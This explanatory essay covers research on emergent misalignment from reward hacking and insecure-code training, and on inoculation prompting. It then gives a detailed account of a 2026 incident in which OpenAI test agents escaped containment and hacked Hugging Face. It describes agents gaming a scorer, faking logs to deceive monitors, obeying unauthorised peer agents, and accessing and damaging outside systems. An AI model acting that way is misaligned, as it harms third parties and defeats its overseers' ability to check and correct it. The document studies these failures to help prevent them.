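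The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make a quick buck. Models trained this way praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). About 20% of GPT‑4o's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful, malicious or deceptive. The rate rose to 65% when the questions were worded like coding tasks. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to general misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that it was strongest in GPT‑4o and in an open coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

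Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither set made the models misaligned on ordinary questions.

The models trained on the teaching requests learned to write the same flawed code, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. A programmer who hides a security hole in a stranger's software is probably dishonest in other ways too, but writing one for a teacher isn't a sign of dishonesty.

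Wang and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT‑4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The researchers also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a scorer that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. A faulty reward can therefore cause broad misalignment even though it gives the model only one number for each answer, which is far less information than a written example contains.

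### Cheating on real coding tasks

Developers are unlikely to train a product on wrong medical advice by accident, but they could much more easily reward cheating that way, since coding models often find ways to pass tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues therefore used coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that had loopholes in their scoring.

The researchers started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They trained it on extra documents, written by a language model, that described ways to cheat on coding tasks. One way was to end the program before any test could run, so that no test could fail. In another version, each task's instructions described the cheats instead. The models then practised the coding tasks by reinforcement learning and learned to cheat, after which the researchers tested their other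 behaviour.

According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, and became more willing to undermine human oversight. Wang and colleagues had seen this last change in a model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming puzzles with wrong tests, based on ImpossibleBench, and described the cheats in the instructions. Another language model then held simulated conversations with the trained model and judged it on eight kinds of bad behaviour. They also tested the trained model in two staged office scenarios. In one, it works as a trading assistant and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. The overall misalignment score is the average of the ten results,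 and a higher score is worse.

Misalignment rose at about the time the model began to cheat, and by the end of training the model was cheating on nearly every task. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, but those runs might have differed in some other way from the start. Runs in which Jose and Stastny had closed the loopholes give a better comparison. The model got the same kind of coding practice in those runs but didn't become more misaligned, so the practice alone was not the cause.

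### Why cheating might spread

A language model learns to write as any of the many kinds of characters in its pretraining text, and later training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant. MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the explanation that the model also learns from this text that cheating tends to go with other bad behaviour. In their account, when training rewards a cheat, it strengthens whatever self-image would make the model likely to cheat, along with everything else that is part of that self-image.

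A rough calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts by acting as a helpful assistant 98% of the time, as someone who cheats only on coding tests 1% of the time, and as a generally dishonest character 1% of the time. The helpful assistant cheats on 2% of tasks, and the other two each cheat on 80%. Suppose also that each rewarded cheat multiplies every character's share by its chance of cheating, and we then rescale the shares to add up to 100%.

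| Rewarded cheats | Helpful assistant | Cheats only on coding tests | Dishonest in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 55.1% | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 48.5% | 48.5% |

Real training changes a network in small steps rather than choosing from three characters, but the table shows why the reward alone can't prevent the spread. The two cheating characters earn the same reward on coding tasks, just as going to the coin and running right did in CoinRun, so their shares stay equal if they start equal. How far the cheating spreads depends on which of the two was easier for the model to adopt before training began.

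The best evidence for this explanation comes from GPT‑4o's internal activity, which Wang and colleagues broke down into 2.1 million features. They looked for features that became more active after training on bad advice and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was active in text from unpleasant characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT‑4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the models trained on bad advice. The reasoning models sometimes described themselves in their working notes as having a "bad boy" persona.

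In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. When they turned up a single feature, as many as 62% of answers were misaligned. They also searched a million web documents for the text most closely connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that the characters come from pretraining.

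These experiments show that such features can cause misalignment, but they do not show that cheating on coding tasks works through the same features. Wang and colleagues' model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive but not broadly misaligned, which suggests that cheating may not always work through these features.

Some of the spread may come from a general habit of giving scorers what they reward, with no change in whether the model sees itself as good or bad. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model only to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training only on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. A general habit of pleasing scorers could explain both increases, while a change in self-image is a less obvious explanation because flattery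 isn't especially villainous.

The explanation would be hard to defend if models changed just as much when cheating was plainly acceptable, or if turning down the persona features left the misbehaviour in place. It would also be weaker if the effect depended mainly on accidents of the training data, and *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives some evidence that it does. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in the length of the answers. With lengths evened out, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. The paper also found only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code, and that result also needs to be checked for differences in answer length.

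The fault may also spread from one model to another. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) found emergent misalignment in reward models. Narrow harmful training changed their preferences more widely without much loss of general ability, so an ordinary test of ability might not reveal the problem. Developers share and reuse reward models, so a faulty one could affect every model they train with it.

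A coding exercise is usually a closed environment, and a developer can delete the files after each attempt. But deleting them doesn't undo the change that the attempt made to the network, and the developer may later give copies of that network access to people's email and computers.

### Permission to cheat

Jose and Stastny had made the loopholes themselves, so they could close them, and this worked. For loopholes that nobody has found, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested a remedy called *inoculation prompting*. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, then removed this permission before testing.

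The model still learns to cheat, but if the proposed mechanism is right, cheating no longer implies anything bad about the model. If permission makes the helpful assistant in the calculation above cheat on 80% of tasks, like the other two characters, each rewarded cheat multiplies all three shares by the same amount. The helpful assistant's share therefore stays at 98% however long training lasts. This would also explain why Betley and colleagues' models did not change when users had asked for the insecure code.

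The mechanism also predicts that misbehavior will spread more if the instructions forbid the cheat but training still rewards it. If the helpful assistant obeys so well that it cheats on only 0.2% of tasks, a single rewarded cheat cuts the assistant's share to about 11%. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misbehavior spread more in reinforcement learning when the instructions described cheating as misaligned. The post's attempt to reproduce this by fine-tuning on written examples failed.

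Permission had large effects in several experiments:

- **Anthropic's coding tasks:** it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, as Dubiński and colleagues report. Anthropic has begun to use the method in training Claude.
- **Llama-3.3-70B:** Jose and Stastny's models cheated but were about as well behaved elsewhere as models that never learned to cheat.
- **Three models in *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*:** a strong version of the prompt reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

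The remedy can also reduce the cheating itself. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked models during training to do things such as hard-code the answers that the tests expected. This made the models less likely to learn the habit in all four settings tested. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated on nearly every task when the training prompt was present and almost never once it was removed.

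Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) explain how this could happen in a separate paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT‑4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general habits less. The content of the instruction also mattered when they trained models on insecure code. A prompt that described the flaws reduced the spread, while a similar prompt that didn't mention them did not.

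Jose and Stastny tried giving the permission earlier, in case a developer cannot control the instructions used in later training. They trained Llama on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find faults in tests. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when an opponent argued against it. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. There were only four or five runs of each kind.

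In other cases, documents can affect how learning to cheat changes a model's other behavior. Jose and Stastny wrote another set that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, a connection the model had not made before. When that model learned to cheat, it judged actions by their consequences more often in its answers to moral questions. They conclude that adding a new association is easier than removing an old one, at least with this amount of text. The model's stated opinion about cheating did not predict how later training would change it, which is a reason not to rely on such statements.

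### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

MacDiarmid and colleagues also gave the cheating models ordinary chat training with human feedback. The models then did well on tests that looked like chats, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on tests where they acted as agents. A developer who tested the models only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern in simpler experiments. They trained GPT‑4o on recipes, of which 80% were normal and 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful chats. The model seemed fine until the instructions asked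 for answers in the form of Python code, when 22.3% were misaligned.

Permission can hide misalignment in the same way. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the teaching experiment with GPT‑4.1, it behaved well on the usual questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. GPT‑4o, the model in the original experiment, did so 0.3% of the time. In another experiment, a model trained with a permission prompt sometimes misbehaved after instructions with the opposite meaning.

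This suggests that some of the apparent benefit comes from testing the model without the words it saw in training. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* makes this objection based on seven experimental setups. Varying the wording of the prompt during training made both the model's good habits and its bad ones carry over better to the test. But the objection probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that some of the protection remained even when the training prompt was present at the test.

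Anthropic's method may also leave less hidden misalignment than these experiments suggest. Most of the experiments trained models on answers written by another model, whereas in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT‑4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions, it gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the training prompt, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Including the reasoning behind each answer also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. They did not test full reinforcement learning, so it is still unknown how much misalignment remains hidden in models like Claude.

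### Cheats supplied in advance, staged tests and uneven replications

Documents or instructions had described the cheats to MacDiarmid and colleagues' models, so the experiment can't show how often a model would learn to cheat in normal training. This is a fairly small problem, since other models have learned to cheat without such help. It is more serious if the descriptions also affected how cheating spread to other misbehaviour. For example, they may have led the model to treat separate tricks as one recognisable kind of wrongdoing. Jose and Stastny's documents raised misalignment on one test before the model had any practice at cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues avoided such a rise only with one particular set of documents, mixed with enough other text that just 1% of the total described cheating.

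Some of the tests are also artificial. In the trading scenario, a series of emails gives the model both a motive and an opportunity to frame a colleague. A model may recognise this as a story and write the dramatic ending. Jose and Stastny's scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often a model would frame someone in a real office. MacDiarmid and colleagues partly addressed this objection by also testing their models in realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

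Results with other models have varied. Jose and Stastny report that an earlier replication by Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from permission to cheat. Some other open models learned to cheat often through reinforcement learning, but their behavior otherwise barely changed. Learning to cheat does change some models more widely, but a developer can't assume that every loophole will have this effect.

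The proposed mechanism allows for such differences. If a model starts with a 10% share for a character that cheats only on coding tests and a 1% share for a generally dishonest one, rewarding cheating raises both shares but keeps their ratio at ten to one, so most of the change stays within coding. However, the explanation is weak because almost any result would fit some choice of starting shares. To test it properly, researchers would have to measure how strongly a model associates cheating with other wrongdoing and use that to predict the spread before training the model to cheat.

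## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a cybersecurity test. Unlike the cheating by Anthropic's coding models, which happened in experiments about cheating and did no harm outside them, this cheating was unplanned and harmed a company that had no part in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the boat-racing program that circled for points as a forerunner.

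### A check that did not exist

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent gets a piece of software with a security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software to decide what safeguards they needed, so it ran them with weaker safeguards than its products have. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

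Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a public model.

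Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. One of them concluded that its task was impossible, because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. It had noticed that other agents were using the same internal software store, and on the evening of 8 July it left a message there asking for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. According to Greenblatt (2026), it took them less than four hours to find a cheat that worked on every task in the test, because it gave them the right flag without using the flaw.

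They could have handed in those flags and passed. But their instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any route except the intended flaw. Some agents had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which describes a check on how the agent got its flag. They expected a scorer to read their logs and disqualify them. OpenAI's own scorer didn't read the logs and accepted the right flag from any source.

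An agent with an impossible task therefore had these choices:

| What the agent does | Did OpenAI want this? | Real result | Result the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops and reports that it cannot solve the task | Yes | Fail | Fail |
| Hands in a flag it got by cheating | No | Pass | Fail |
| Cheats, and makes its log look like an honest solution | No | Pass | Pass, if the fake worked |

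The scorer checked only the flag, so breaking into another company, or harming outsiders in any other way, could not lower an agent's score.

OpenAI's scorer had a specification error: it accepted flags that weren't evidence of an agent's skill at using the intended flaw. This error didn't cause the break-in, because an agent that knew about it could have submitted its flag on 9 July and finished. The agents instead spent days trying to satisfy the check they had read about, which OpenAI says didn't improve their scores. The instruction to use only the intended flaw correctly described what OpenAI wanted, but the agents treated it as a description of how the scorer worked and tried to get around it.

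### What happened to Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in the test numbered at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the board. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents were active on the board while the attack was growing, and over 90% of them quickly took part.

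The agents had reached the internet by 8 July and were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by the afternoon of 11 July. OpenAI states in its technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained production passwords and limited internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They put some of the private data on public pages, partly encrypted.

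Hugging Face reported narrower damage than OpenAI did. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. It found that the only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets that seemed connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related test. It reported no effect on the other models and datasets its customers use. The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI's list covers Hugging Face's internal systems as well as its customers' files. They also suggest that the agents were looking for something specific, because the agents had access to far more than they took.

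The agents harmed others on a smaller scale. They took over a program that a customer was running on the cloud service Modal and used someone's account at another company to store files. They also attacked OpenAI. Their heavy use had already knocked out the software store on 4 July, and on 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

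Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on purpose. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July.

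### Answers or the scorer

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but their accounts of what the agents were looking for differ. In its technical report, OpenAI says that the agents looked online for the solutions to their tasks. Hugging Face's investigators had also guessed that the attacker was looking for solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

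They looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason each agent gave in its working notes:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Passwords and infrastructure that might be useful | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
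| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators used a language model to sort the agents by motive. About 60% were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% in solutions or records. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the model's sorting closely. The categories can also overlap, since an agent might want a record of someone else's attempt to see how the scorer had judged it.

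The scorer explanation fits the sequence of events better. The agents could already produce every flag, so they had little reason to steal answers, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI partly supports this explanation. It says that in many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag because of what they believed about the scorer. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in emphasis, but the difference matters for prevention, because protecting the answers better would not have satisfied agents that wanted to see how the scorer worked.

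Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article of 16 October 2026, gives a third version, in which the agents attacked to hide their cheating. This is partly right. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to hide it from the automated scorer, but found only rare and weak signs of agents planning to deceive people.

The investigators worked unpaid at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and their independence was limited. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, although they say it removed nothing important without a note. They could not run the research model themselves. Their remit did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's safeguards were.

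The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, to read them. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had lied. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable, because the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that had sent them, but the descriptions of what the agents wanted are less reliable.

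### Impossible tasks and no acceptable way to stop

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that a model had already solved.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible to solve as intended. The test's creators estimate that in 30% to 40% of the programs, the intended flaw cannot be used to get the flag. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, which may be because OpenAI's scorer accepted any correct flag, so a model could pass some of these tasks by getting the flag another way.

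According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined how the test was graded and found that an agent that admitted defeat got the same failing mark as one caught cheating. Knox thinks this was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

The arithmetic is simple. Let a pass be worth 1 and a fail 0, and let p be the chance that a cheat succeeds. On an impossible task, stopping is worth 0 and cheating is worth p, so cheating is better even if it works only once in a thousand attempts. A penalty c for getting caught changes the value of cheating to

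p − (1 − p)c

which is negative when c is greater than p / (1 − p). If one cheat in five succeeds, any penalty above 0.25 makes stopping the better choice. If half of them succeed, the penalty has to exceed 1.

A designer could instead give partial credit for stopping honestly. With a credit of 0.3, an agent whose cheats succeed one time in five would score higher on average by stopping. But so would an agent with a 25% chance of solving the task properly, and the test would underestimate its ability. A penalty of 0.3 for getting caught cheating avoids this, because an honest attempt then scores an average of 0.25, stopping scores 0, and cheating scores −0.04. The penalty works only if someone catches the cheat, and OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating.

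Knox's point explains why an agent that already had the goal of passing might cheat, but not why these agents pursued that goal so strongly. The July runs were a test, so the agents must have acquired that goal during training.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high reward. In its notes, the agent wondered whether this was allowed and decided that it only needed to solve the task.

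In another exercise, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time on a practice social network, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time there and earned the reward. OpenAI says it tries to repair broken exercises but runs too many to be sure each one can be solved honestly.

The second exercise has the same fault as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. The instruction required a result that no permitted action could produce, and the reward depended on that result, so an agent that reported the missing function would have failed. Rewarding agents in training for finding another way in such cases teaches them to get round obstacles, even limits that somebody set deliberately.

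According to OpenAI's review, this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, rose sharply. OpenAI says the rewarded probing may have contributed to what happened in July. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, since nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether it would behave differently. Anthropic's experiments with coding models make the link more plausible. Financiarul mentions a closer parallel, in which a model that Anthropic had repeatedly rewarded for known shortcuts reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers in a cybersecurity exercise.

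OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, which is useful in an agent that has to work for days on a difficult problem. In ExploitGym, the agents rarely gave up, and those that did more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. OpenAI had given some of them far more room to reason than its customers get, to measure the most they could do. Extra effort lets an agent make more attempts at a solvable task, but when the task is impossible, the agent runs out of honest attempts and puts the rest of its effort into other things.

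### Goals taken from other agents

Agents on the message board could also take instructions from each other. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent was going to run commands on Hugging Face's systems, but paused after noting that its task did not cover them. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the commands.

Some agents directed much of the work. About ten hours after one agent started the board, another arrived with the same impossible task but a much larger budget. The first agent sent the newcomer its notes, and the newcomer then organised hundreds of agents. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. The effort to deceive the scorer, which stuck agents had begun, could now continue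 after their runs ended.

Many agents gave up their own chance of passing to help. Some experiments on the scorer could ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or expected to fail anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget wrote that its prospects were already close to zero and called the sacrifice "rational". Others agreed only after their peers pressured them.

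This makes it hard to say exactly what the agents' learned goal was. An agent that wanted only its own pass would not have sacrificed it. Many wrote about helping their peers or the "collective", and OpenAI says some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and collected passwords and access in case they were useful to the group. Bostrom's idea of instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources, but it also predicts that they will protect themselves, and many of these agents did the opposite.

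The agents' habit of cooperating probably came from training in which cooperation was right. OpenAI trains its agents to divide up a task and exchange messages through an official tool, where a message usually comes from a partner with the same assignment. The messages on the improvised board came instead from strangers with no authority. Similarly, the agent that learned to follow a reliable partner through coloured spheres went on to follow an unreliable one. If this explanation is right, goal misgeneralization contributed alongside the faulty rewards. The two causes are hard to separate because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the unofficial messages too.

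Some agents read the board, wrote that the activity was unethical and left. One proposed a polite email to the owner of a private dataset, and asked the others to agree or object. Another agent, the one that had found the Hugging Face passwords, vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and no agent sent it. The veto shows that the agents could recognise a limit and obey it, but most did so only in minor matters. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and none where an agent tried to.

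### Was this a failure of containment?

OpenAI (2026) presented the break-in as a security incident when it first disclosed its involvement on 21 July. There is a good case for explaining it only in those terms. The agents got out through flaws in software that OpenAI had chosen to make available to them. In a sealed environment, they could have tried to cheat the scorer for a week and wasted only computer time.

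People also missed several chances to stop them. An OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a run of the same test in which agents were already using such a board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The software store went down a week later, and OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests. The managers who handled that failure did not know what the messages meant.

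But containment explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face, not why they went there. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to break into computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that customers get. OpenAI calls this result preliminary, and the supporting software may have limited what the model could do as well as what it tried to do. Even so, the result suggests that the risk depends heavily on a model's goals in a given setting.

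An invented example shows how the two kinds of protection combine. Suppose 20,000 agents each have a 5% chance of trying to get out, and each one that tries has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.001)²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Making the agents a hundred times less likely to try, or the environment a hundred times harder to breach, lowers this to about 1%. Doing both lowers it to about 0.01%. With this many agents, neither a mostly well-behaved model nor a mostly secure environment is enough. The calculation also treats the agents as independent, but in July they weren't, because once a few had a way out, they told the rest.

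OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue and now attributes it to models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. The newer explanation describes the cause better, but OpenAI both trains and contains its agents, so it is responsible for the security failure as well as the misalignment.

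### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI calls this the most severe activity of its kind it has found from its models. It is less clear how often milder versions happen. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. IBTimes UK reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of these cases were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. The complaint names the Wikimedia Foundation, Australian government websites and the software repository RubyGems among the places involved.

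Financiarul reports more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading developers left their test environments and attacked outside organisations, including websites of US government agencies. Neither count includes the number of runs in which nothing went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an agent is to do this. OpenAI's technical report describes the events of July as something closer to a freak accident, but that is difficult to accept given the number of other incidents.

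Ordinary users report trouble too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects complaints about AI agents from public posts, and its July 2026 edition has 3,607 of them. One report can fall under several headings:

| Type of complaint | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
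| Unauthorised access | 237 | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Unauthorised communication | 73 | 2.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |

About 79% of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and a language model assigned the harm labels. People rarely post about an agent that did its job, and they are more likely to post about a dramatic failure than a dull one. The collection is therefore useful as a list of what goes wrong, but it gives almost no basis for estimating how often. It suggests that agents exceed their instructions in everyday work as well as in tests, usually by doing too much of something the user wanted.

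OpenAI's technical report stresses how rare the combination of conditions in July was. Many tasks were impossible, the agents had very large budgets, the usual safeguards were off, and thousands of copies shared one piece of software. But a developer that tests a powerful model for dangerous abilities has reasons to set very hard tasks, allow plenty of time and turn off safeguards that would hide what the model can do. Such tests are therefore likely to remain among the riskier settings for running an agent.

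### What OpenAI has changed

Some of the remedies address the agents' goals. OpenAI is making wider use of scorers that grade how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These scorers reward the agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them, and to stay within their permissions on long tasks even if they find a password or another agent tries to persuade them otherwise.

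These changes address the faults that the July runs exposed, but they will be hard to get right. Rewarding agents for stopping requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and the test's creators could only estimate that. The agents were also very good at working out what a scorer would reward. If a model learns that reporting a broken task earns a reward, it may start reporting tasks that are only difficult.

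OpenAI is also isolating its test environments more strictly. It now requires a second model to monitor the working notes of every agent that uses tools in training or tests and runs on a model at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This result is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind.

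Monitoring also depends on accurate records. The agents tried to falsify theirs, and the two reports give different accounts of the result. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its scorers and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which the record of some action was false. All of these were small, obvious trials, though the investigators point out that a better fake would have been harder to find. The agents did not falsify their written reasoning, and they often wrote openly about what they were faking and why. A monitor that reads this reasoning would therefore have caught them, but it might do worse with agents that expected someone to read it.

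Staff who receive a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An episode on 20 September suggests this may not always work. According to California's complaint, an agent in training got out of its environment and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run allegedly continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. OpenAI later decided not to release its GPT‑6.1 Astra model, citing security problems, and has also announced a halt to training its most advanced systems, Financiarul reports.

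California is asking the court to order OpenAI to end what the state calls a public nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which is probably too little to change how a company of OpenAI's size runs its tests. A court order could matter much more, because it could set conditions for OpenAI to meet before running such tests again.
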